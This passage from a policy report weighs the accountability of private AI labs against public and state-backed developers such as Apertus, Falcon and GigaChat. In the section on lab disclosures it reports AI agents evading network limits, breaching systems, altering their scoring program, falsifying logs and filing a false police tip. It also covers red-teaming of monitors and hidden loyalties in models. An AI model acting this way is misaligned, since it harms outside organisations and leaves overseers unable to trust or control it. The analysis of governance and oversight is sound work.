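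OpenAI said in June that it hadn't decided when to hold its own share sale. New shares would reduce the Foundation's 26% stake but not its right to appoint directors, which doesn't depend on the size of the stake. The sale would affect incentives more than formal rules. Staff and directors would see the company's value move every day, which would worsen the incentive problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe.

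### Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic gives the equivalent role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as five people with no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) set out the original plan, under which the trustees would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the Trust elects four.

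Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the Trust's appointees had become a majority of the board. One of the four appointees resigned in May, and the seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, two of them the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie. The Trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat.

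Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, Anthropic says, and the founders helped choose the first group. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, called this arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The four trustees in October were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the group is suited to good governance in general but not to AI safety in particular. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They influence the company mainly by choosing directors.

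Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Before the sale, it created one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors the Trust doesn't choose. The seven founders own the company that holds this share, and they decide by majority how to vote it.

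Figures in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, imply that Anthropic's seven founders together own roughly 10% of the company but control 50.1% of the votes. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a public benefit fund, so there are about 17 billion shares in total. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and the same voting power. If they can't agree, their votes are cast in proportion to everyone else's. Their special voting power ends once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days.

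The public can't outvote the founders, however many shares it buys, and neither could a government that took a stake in ordinary shares. Anthropic's employees hold a class of shares that carry votes on only a few matters, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Appoints the directors | The Foundation appoints all of them | The Trust appoints four of seven, and the founders control the vote on three |
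| Chooses those who appoint | The Foundation's own board | Existing trustees, after consulting the company |
| Decides to release a model | The chief executive or a designated person | Not clear from the prospectus |
| Can halt a release | The Foundation's safety committee | The Trust, indirectly, by replacing directors |

Because the Trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuses it from having a fully independent nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The board's safety and risk committee, by contrast, consisted of two directors from outside the company.

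OpenAI's arrangement is formally stronger because it names a body that can stop a release. Anthropic's protects the company better from outside investors, but it relies on seven founders remaining committed to their stated goals. Neither gives the public any say in who holds these powers, although California's attorney general can hold OpenAI to its agreement.

### What happened to the promises to pause

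In 2023, Anthropic committed in its safety policy to pause training if its safety measures weren't ready for a more powerful model. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

The labs' defence is that one company can't slow the others. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), Amodei wrote in September that the industry must slow down, and both he and Altman promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. Amodei also argued that democracies could slow down only so far without losing their lead over China. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as meaning that the company will accept the evaluators but won't slow down alone.

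The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, rejected that defence on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The center's newsletter *AISN #86* reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark signed, along with people who want AI to develop faster, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. So many signatures from people who disagree about AI risk are evidence of distrust, but they don't show that Anthropic is less safe than its rivals. The withdrawn commitment is better evidence, because it shows that a company can cancel a promise made only to itself.

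OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had also announced a two-week pause of some training in August. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The halts delayed OpenAI while its rivals kept working, and they are better evidence than a written policy that a private lab can stop. However, OpenAI alone decided when the danger had passed.

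### What the labs disclosed about their models

The September halt followed a more serious failure. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) got around network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and security tests. They compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They also altered the program that scored them and falsified their activity logs, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, who rely on a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly. Engineers had noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody understood its significance until an audit in July.

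After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published in October, described further actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. One model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police, who had treated the tip as spam, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*.

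The labs were more open than Petrobras, whose managers hid their bribery scheme until the police uncovered it. But this comparison is too generous to the labs, because a model's mistake is less embarrassing for an executive to admit than a bribe. The labs also chose what to search for and what to publish. They were only partly accountable, because they investigated themselves, explained the findings and set their own penalties.

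The labs' regular safety reports raise the same problem, because each company writes its own. The reports describe how a new model behaved in tests, including behaviour the company would rather not have seen. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*.

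### Three dismissals

On 9 October OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

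Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, and letting staff send anything to outsiders would be careless when models can be dangerous. But if an employee can lose a job over how a warning reached an outside evaluator, colleagues will be slower to raise warnings. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement on safety.

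### Outsiders with a desk in the building

Outside evaluators now have far more access to private labs than they did a year ago. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access much like an employee's, and it compared them to bank examiners. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic says it can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study how AI models behave or work internally. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

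An earlier test suggests that such access is useful. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October, reported several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. It also reported that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training) runs when the work began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. The summer's incidents also gave it reason to tighten its monitoring, so the change can't be credited to METR alone. Still, few companies in any industry let outsiders publish findings like these.

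Evaluators inside AI labs are only partly comparable to bank examiners. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a bank doesn't pay its supervisor, and that the supervisor can move from questions to warnings to orders, and can ultimately freeze a product or make the bank raise capital. Evaluators inside an AI lab can look, warn and publish, but they can't stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying them from a fund to which all the labs contribute and letting them halt a short list of actions, such as releasing a model above a certain level of ability.

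A supervisor with real powers may not use them. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed in 2023, but it never used its strongest power.

A public developer could admit evaluators on the same terms, and a law could give those evaluators the power to halt a release. A private lab could already grant that power by contract. But chief executives and ministers both have little reason to give evaluators that power.

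### Which outside checks would still bind a public developer?

The strongest check on the labs in 2026 has been the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency that can sue companies and compel them to hand over documents. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify*.

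The FTC polices companies, so it would have no obvious authority over a lab run by the federal government. A chartered corporation might also fall outside its authority. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that nobody could sue the US Postal Service under antitrust law because it is part of the government. Congress could write the FTC's authority into a public developer's charter, but the agency would then be investigating the president's own project. President Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members in March 2025, so commissioners who angered the White House could expect little protection.

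State law would constrain a public developer even less. A California law signed in 2025 makes developers of frontier models report serious incidents to the state, and makes AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish safety plans. American states generally can't regulate the federal government without Congress's consent, so a federal developer could ignore the law. Even if the law applied, a public developer that gave its model away might never earn enough revenue to have to publish a safety plan.

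The European Union's AI Act would cover a state lab, because its definition of a provider includes public authorities. A lab that offered a general-purpose model in Europe would have to document it and, if the model were powerful enough, assess and reduce its risks. However, the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and a government could classify much of a frontier lab's work that way. The EU also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems in July, which suggests that the rules on private firms are negotiable too.

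In principle, courts can make any private lab pay for the harm it causes. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes using that threat as an incentive. Governments would authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a high standard of care, and developers that joined voluntarily would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. This incentive works only if developers fear lawsuits. People can sue the US government for negligence under a 1946 law, but that law excludes decisions that involve policy judgement, and a decision to release a model would probably count as one. A public developer would therefore already have much of this protection without having to be certified.

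Suing a lab over its mission is harder than suing it for damages. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor of OpenAI, sued to undo its conversion into a for-profit business and remove Sam Altman. A judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the court didn't settle whether the conversion was proper.

Investors can discipline a lab by refusing to give it more money, and OpenAI needs a great deal of it. They watch spending closely, but in 2023 they used their influence to undo a board decision meant to protect OpenAI's mission. A legislature would control a public developer's funding. Voters can remove legislators, which is an advantage over investors, but Congress's withdrawal of money from public broadcasting shows how easily a funding decision can become a judgement on content.

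Competition can also weaken a lab's safeguards. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that cheaper Chinese models with fewer restrictions might lead Anthropic and OpenAI to rethink their own. A public developer alongside private labs could face the same pressure. If the state took over every lab in the country, it would have no domestic competitors, and users could not easily tell if it had fallen behind.

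Departing staff have told the public more about the labs' safety problems than investors have. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. He also said the company didn't yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Anthropic didn't dismiss him for these statements.

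Employees of a federal lab would have whistleblower protections that many private employees lack, and a minister could not dismiss them as easily as OpenAI dismissed its three researchers. But a government can classify their work, and then an employee who describes a danger to a journalist risks prison. A researcher who leaves OpenAI can also take a job at Anthropic, as Coxon did, whereas one who resigned in protest from a state monopoly would have to leave the field or the country.

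## What have publicly owned and state-backed AI developers achieved so far?

Several governments already own or fund an AI developer, so this section can use direct evidence rather than analogies with oil companies or broadcasters. None of these developers has built a frontier model, but their records show what a given amount of public money buys and who uses the result.

### Apertus

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, build the AI model Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. They released it in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The state's support was mostly computing time. According to EPFL AI Center's *Apertus*, the model and some related research received more than 10 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour) on the public supercomputer Alps, along with money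 from the board that oversees the federal universities.

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, puts the training run for the larger Apertus model at about 6 million GPU-hours. The training costs it lists for DeepSeek's V3 and the American Olmo 3.1 both work out to $2 per GPU-hour. At that price, the Apertus run would have cost about $12 million.

The Swiss team publishes the weights (the trained parameters), the training data, the code and a charter of principles for the model's behaviour. Outsiders who suspect a bias can therefore look for its cause, which they can't do with ChatGPT or Claude. The team also left websites out of the training data if they had asked not to be crawled, even where older collections already contained them. AIAL's *Apertus* (2026) graded the official summary of the training data and gave its document section 87 out of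 100 for transparency, but its general information only 48 for clarity.

Version 1.5 followed in July 2026 and can also handle images and sound. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compares the 70-billion-parameter version with other models that anyone can download. The table shows some of the results, as percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Apertus 1.5 | Olmo 3.1 | K2-V2 | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 |
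|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (billions) | 70 | 32 | 70 | 31 | 27 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 56 | 66 | 73 | 85 | 82 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 32 | 35 | 54 | 72 | 62 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 64 | 80 | 86 | 96 | 90 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 70 | 87 | 75 | 92 | 96 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 88 | 87 | 31 | 91 | 88 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland | 70 | 61 | 71 | 78 | 74 |

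Gemma, from Google, and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, are fairly small models that their makers give away. Both beat Apertus at almost everything, including questions about Switzerland. GPQA offers four answers to each question, so guessing would score 25%. The Swiss team ran these tests on its own model and had reason to present it favorably, which makes the bad results easier to believe.

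Public funding can't be the whole explanation, because K2-V2 comes from a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi, is just as open, and does much better on science and mathematics. (Its poor score for following instructions may come from the test setting, since Xu and colleagues switched off every model's extended reasoning.)

Apertus 1.5, the best Swiss public model of July 2026, performs roughly as well on two tests as the frontier did more than three years earlier. It scores 77% on MMLU, an easier knowledge test, and 70% on HumanEval. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 scored 86% and 67%. The comparison is crude because the test conditions differed. If anything, it favours Apertus, since the questions have been circulating online ever since. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus and likes it, gave a more favourable estimate for the first version, placing it about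 two years behind the best American models at its launch (Ibrahim, 2026, *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*).

Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Apertus team, says in EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the project is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

Apertus does well at tasks that companies have little reason to work on. Xu and colleagues asked bilingual people to rate translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, without knowing which model had produced them. The small Apertus model averaged 77 out of 100. EuroLLM, a European research model nearly three times its size, scored 3.5, and a small model from the French company Mistral scored zero. The raters were the researchers themselves and people in their professional network, and the test included no frontier model, so the result doesn't show that Apertus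 is the best Romansh translator available.

Use of Apertus is growing from a low base. Ibrahim reports four million downloads, at least 70 known deployments and more than a hundred adapted versions. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate administrative documents, mainly in its migration office, which handles personal papers in many languages and doesn't want to send them to a foreign company. A Basel newsroom uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. But the Zurich agency Liip tested Apertus for an assistant that answers residents' questions and has not used it for clients, because its answers strayed too often from the documents they were supposed to rely on. The researchers began to get direct feedback from real-world use only in September 2026, when the Swiss company Proton added Apertus to its assistant Lumo (Anchisi, 2026, *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI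 assistant*). Private labs have had that kind of feedback from millions of people since 2022.

### Four other ways to back a developer

| Developer | Owner | Support from the state | A large model and its parameters | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, Abu Dhabi | The emirate's government | Research budget | Falcon-H1, 34 billion | Weights |
| GigaChat, Russia | Sber, a bank the state controls | Indirect, through the bank | GigaChat 3 Ultra, 702 billion | Weights of some versions |
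| Sovereign model programme, South Korea | Competing private firms | Chips, data and money | SK Telecom's A.X K1, 519 billion | Weights |
| Mistral, France | Private shareholders | Contracts and a small stake | Large 4, about 1 trillion | Weights of many models |

Parameter counts are a poor guide to quality, and the very large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word.

The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research body in Abu Dhabi, develops the Falcon models. They briefly led a widely watched ranking of downloadable models in 2023, first with a 40-billion-parameter model and then with one of 180 billion. Few companies released good models for free at that time. Meta and several Chinese firms soon did, and the institute moved to smaller models, some of them specialised in Arabic. Lu and colleagues list 4,096 advanced chips for training Falcon-H1, the same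 number as for Apertus. In 2024 Abu Dhabi's state investment fund MGX bought shares in OpenAI, which suggests that even a very rich government didn't expect its own institute to reach the frontier.

GigaChat belongs to Sber, Russia's largest bank, which is just over half state-owned. Sber earned roughly $17 billion in 2024, so it can pay for a large model without asking parliament for money, though American sanctions make the best chips hard to buy. In November 2025 it released the weights of its 702-billion-parameter model. The model is hard for outsiders to judge because most published scores come from Sber or from a Russian set of tests that Sber's researchers helped create.

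South Korea tried to deal with the soft budget constraint by holding a contest. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams and budgeted about 530 billion won (some $380 million), mainly for chips and data. The goal was to reach 95% of the performance of leading models. The ministry planned to review the teams every six months and drop the weakest. Test scores counted for 40 points, expert opinion for 35 and user opinion for 25.

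South Korea's sovereign AI competition made its first cut in January 2026. Naver, the country's biggest internet company, lost its place because its model reused a trained component from Alibaba's Qwen, which the judges thought defeated the purpose of a sovereign model. NC AI was also eliminated. The ministry then softened the cut a little by reopening a place and giving it to a start-up, Motif Technologies. LG's entry ranked seventh in the world among downloadable models that month on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index. That is a better independent result than any fully public developer on this list has had since Falcon in 2023.

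Mistral is a private company that this report classes as a national champion. Its largest shareholder is the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, and the French state investment bank Bpifrance holds a small stake. Governments help mostly as customers. In November 2025 France and Germany announced a partnership with Mistral and the software company SAP to supply AI for public administration. Lu and colleagues describe it as running entirely in European data centres under a board of European nationals. Mistral trained its Large 3 model on 3,000 chips, fewer than Apertus used. When Large 3 was released in December 2025, users of a public comparison site ranked it sixth among downloadable models. Its trillion-parameter successor came out in late October 2026.

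The company has been less successful with consumers. Its assistant, Le Chat, had under 4% of the French market in mid-2025, according to *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), although President Macron had urged people to download it.

Mistral also shows how a national champion can influence government policy. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, partly to protect European developers. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder, and he lobbied publicly against strict rules. Weeks after negotiators settled the law, Mistral announced a partnership to sell its models through Microsoft. The deal was legal, and the French government, which had argued for European independence, could not stop it because it had no control over the company.

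### How much money is enough?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest roughly $740 billion in 2026, according to figures Fortune reported in October. Supporters of a British AI Corporation, a proposed public developer, have suggested £250 million (about $330 million), which equals about four hours of the four companies' planned spending.

That comparison is a bit unfair, because most of the $740 billion goes into buildings and chips that will last for years and serve other customers too. A closer one is what a single lab spends on developing models. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about $5 billion of computing power on research and training in 2024, mostly on experiments rather than final training runs for released models. The British sum is about a fifteenth of that, and the labs have grown a lot since then.

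At $2 per GPU-hour, though, £250 million would buy around 165 million GPU-hours, enough to repeat Apertus's main training run 27 times. A British developer with that budget would still be far from the frontier, but it could afford to train a much better model than the Swiss one.

Money doesn't explain everything either. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million GPU-hours for its final run, less than half as many as Apertus, and on slightly weaker chips. It scored 76% on the MMLU-Pro test, while the first Apertus, released nine months later, scored 45%. Lu and colleagues warn that GPU-hour figures like these usually leave out the experiments and failed attempts before a final run. The Swiss team also limited itself to openly available data, about 40% of it in languages other than English. Even so, such a large gap despite twice the computing time suggests that a lack of know-how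 held Apertus back more than a lack of chips.

Tan, Jackson and colleagues favour public AI, yet they accept much of this. They write that a $30 million model or a $500 million data centre does not meaningfully compete with the leading labs. In their view, bureaucracy, a lack of access to risk capital, limited skill in making products and a strong fear of copyright lawsuits hold public laboratories back. The result is scattered publicly funded models that hardly anyone uses. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, add that European single-language projects divided the available public computing power so finely that none had enough for a frontier model.

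*Airbus for AI* proposes merging the national efforts into one company, starting with about four laboratories. The company would train large models centrally, and national bodies would adapt and run them. If ten countries contributed $330 million each, it would have $3.3 billion, two-thirds of what OpenAI spent on research computing two years ago, so a merger would narrow the gap without closing it. It would also bring back a problem that Airbus solved only by letting engineers overrule governments about what to build.

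### Can a public developer hire the people?

In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Glenn Lockwood, who works in the AI infrastructure business, disputes a 2024 Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper's hope that "more affordable mission-driven staff" could build public systems. He says no such people exist in AI, and he expects talent to keep leaving for industry until a government offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers. He also objects that most of the cost of a public AI programme would go on duplicating existing data centres and models, not on the poverty or health projects that advocates promote.

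Pay figures illustrate the first objection. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. A public developer that matched this for 200 people would spend $300 million, nearly all of the £250 million. Paying them £145,000 each, the top of the usual range at Britain's AI Security Institute, would cost £29 million.

That institute's chief scientist worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer came from OpenAI. These hires are the best evidence against Lockwood's claim that a mission can't make up for pay, but the evidence is limited because the institute tests other developers' models. Its researchers get early access to the most capable systems in the world, which a public developer three years behind the frontier could not offer. Apertus manages with a core team of 23, many of them young researchers,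 and universities are used to their best people leaving. Several of Falcon's early researchers left in 2023 to found a start-up.

Lockwood's own examples point to a way round the pay problem. The American government owns the Oak Ridge and Los Alamos laboratories, but contractors run them and employ the staff outside the civil service. Lockwood treats this as a reason not to build public AI, though it is only a reason not to build it inside a ministry. Sitaraman and Parek make a related point about countries such as China and the United Arab Emirates, where companies close to the state can recruit worldwide in a way that government departments often can't. When a contractor runs the work, however, ministers and parliaments know less about what it is doing.

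His second objection is harder to answer. Someone who wants an AI service for veterans doesn't need to own a frontier model.

### Does a public developer have to be at the frontier?

For many purposes, a model doesn't need to be at the frontier. Ticino's migration office needs accurate translation and confidentiality, and it gets both from a model well behind those of the leading private labs. A government can get further by adapting what others have built. Singapore's public SEA-LION project took a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta and continued training it on Southeast Asian languages. Based on figures in Lu and colleagues' guide, this took about 76,000 GPU-hours, a little over 1% of what Apertus's training run needed.

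This approach depends on companies continuing to give models away. Tan, Vincent and colleagues point out that Meta and others can stop whenever they like, or tighten the licence for the next version. They also argue that free weights are useless to most people without someone to host the model, update it and make it safe, so they want public money to fund that work too. An adapted private model has also been trained on data that nobody outside the company has seen. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim this was one reason for building a version of SEA-LION on Apertus, but added that truly open development rules out some data and lowers quality somewhat.

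A public assistant for everyone, by contrast, has to compete with better products that people can use instead. Lu and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together had 88% of the market for selling model access to businesses. They advise governments not to compete directly with dominant providers, and to look for work where trust, local knowledge or accountability matters most. Several of them helped to build SEA-LION or Apertus, so their advice draws on experience, but it may also reflect an interest in setting a target that such projects can meet.

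Lagging behind the frontier hurts a public developer most when its purpose is to help keep private labs safe. A team that has trained a model like GPT-4 has learned a great deal about how training works, which would help a regulator. It has learned much less about agents that escape from their test environments, because its own model isn't capable enough to do that. Britain's institute deals with this by testing the labs' models instead of building its own, at a small fraction of the expense.

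### Whose politics ends up in the model?

People worry that a state model will tell them what the government wants them to hear. Researchers have measured this, and the clearest results are for models built by companies that no state owns.

Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and foreign models in a study published in 2026. DeepSeek refused to answer 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3%. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Baidu is a listed private company. But a 2023 regulation requires every public AI service in China to uphold "core socialist values", and providers need official clearance before they launch. A gap this large can therefore arise without state ownership.

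Russia allows a rough comparison between state-owned and private AI developers under the same laws. In 2025, Noels, Bied and colleagues asked 14 models about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, and checked for both refusals and facts left out without notice. The models included GigaChat, from state-owned Sber, and one from privately owned Yandex. Across all 14 models, the censorship mostly suited the provider's home audience. Both Russian companies work under laws that punish "discrediting" the army, so state ownership may add little censorship beyond what the law already requires.

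Comparing state-owned and private models is misleading when the state-owned ones come mostly from countries with strict content rules. Suppose ownership has no effect, and models refuse 35% of political questions in countries with strict rules and 3% elsewhere. If eight of ten state-owned models come from strict countries and only two of ten private ones do, the state-owned models will refuse 28.6% on average and the private ones 9.4%. A researcher who ignored the content rules would wrongly attribute this gap of about 19 points to public ownership. Djankov and colleagues' study of media owners had the same problem because it grouped the BBC with military television.

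Democratic governments can also influence private models. A July 2025 executive order required American federal agencies to buy only language models that meet the administration's standard of ideological neutrality. Private owners can influence their models too. That month, users noticed that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and the Palestinians.

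State media content can get into AI models without a government order or the developer's agreement. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2025) found large amounts of Chinese state-coordinated news in a public collection of training text, and found that commercial models described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Apertus has a milder version of the problem, since its makers also train on internet text as they find it. According to Ibrahim's *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (2025), Apertus reproduces biases already present in large commercial systems.

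The Swiss work also suggests how easily an owner could change a model's values on purpose. In the last stage of training the small Apertus model, Xu and colleagues taught it to follow their published charter more closely. Its score for agreeing with the charter rose by 9.9 points and its chat answers improved by about as much, while its other test results changed by no more than a few points. A team that wanted a model to be more favourable to a minister could try the same method, and a drop in ability wouldn't reveal the change. An outsider could find such a change in the Swiss model because the charter, the training data and the versions from before and after the main stages of training are all public, but GigaChat's users have nothing comparable.

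No one has reported Swiss politicians asking for changes to Apertus, but so few people use it that they would have had little to gain by asking.

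## Which lessons fail to carry over to frontier AI?

A minister who captures a broadcaster gets friendlier coverage, and one who captures an oil company gets money and jobs for friends. Capturing a frontier AI developer may give a minister new ways to watch, coerce or attack people, which neither of the others does, so the damage could be different in kind from anything at Petrobras or Rai.

Mass surveillance has required many people. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff for some 16 million people, roughly one for every 180, and many more informants. A model that reads every message would remove most of the expense of having people read letters, along with the people who might object to the work. Frontier models can also be used for attack. The Cairo Review mentions reports from June 2026 that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos,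 then Anthropic's most capable model, to find weaknesses in Chinese networks.

The older institutions also relied on staff who could refuse orders, leak documents or go on strike. A government that replaces officials with AI systems loses that check even if nobody intends it to.

### One project or several?

Forethought, a British research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, has developed this worry furthest. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that anyone seizing power has always needed other people to cooperate, and describe three ways AI could remove that need. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them personally. Someone inside a developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which might then pass it on to its successors. Or a small group could keep the best tools for hacking, planning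 and weapons design to itself. Company executives could pose this threat as well as heads of state, but a head of state already commands an army. The argument depends on forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

An earlier Forethought paper, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), concluded that merging the leading labs would concentrate power, while the effects on security and on the race with China could be good or bad. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) A single project would have fewer entry points to protect but might attract heavier attacks sooner.

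Whether several projects are safer than one depends on how often the others could stop an attempt to seize power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the head of any project has a 2% chance of trying to seize power with it, and that an attempt succeeds if nobody else has a comparable model. With one project, the danger is 2%. With five, the chance that at least one head tries is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, so five projects are safer only if the other four, perhaps with the government's help, would stop more than about 79% of attempts. That seems plausible when the projects are a few months apart, and much less so if one of them pulls far ahead.

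### The case for the state

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks governments will take over frontier AI development whether or not anyone recommends it. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected it to resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Lockheed Martin more than a seizure, with the labs, cloud companies and government working together and the core researchers moving into a secure building.

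He argues that start-ups can't keep their models from Chinese spies, and that a government with a clear lead could give up some of it to work on safety. He also trusts a constitution and a military chain of command, which have lasted more than two centuries, over a chief executive who answers to hardly anyone. He thinks leaving the job to start-ups would be worse, though he doesn't expect officials to do it especially well.

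The point about spies is partly right. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that no AI company then met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Stopping a hostile state is harder still. But government custody doesn't guarantee security either. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union from inside the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built it. A law could also require private labs to meet a higher security level.

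In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal worry more about dependence on private suppliers than about spies. Their example is Elon Musk, who withheld his company's Starlink satellite service from a Ukrainian attack. A supplier with no rivals can raise its prices, and one whose leaders disagree with the government can withhold something the government needs. A state with its own data centres, models and staff would have an alternative. Sitaraman and Pascal also expect a public developer to face more scrutiny from Congress, courts and the press than a private lab does.

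Sitaraman and Pascal, unlike Aschenbrenner, want public systems to exist alongside private ones, with rules to keep the private market competitive. Much of Forethought's objection therefore does not apply to their proposal. Their prediction about scrutiny is more doubtful, because the military work they hope a public developer would do is the kind governments most often classify.

### Sharing control between countries

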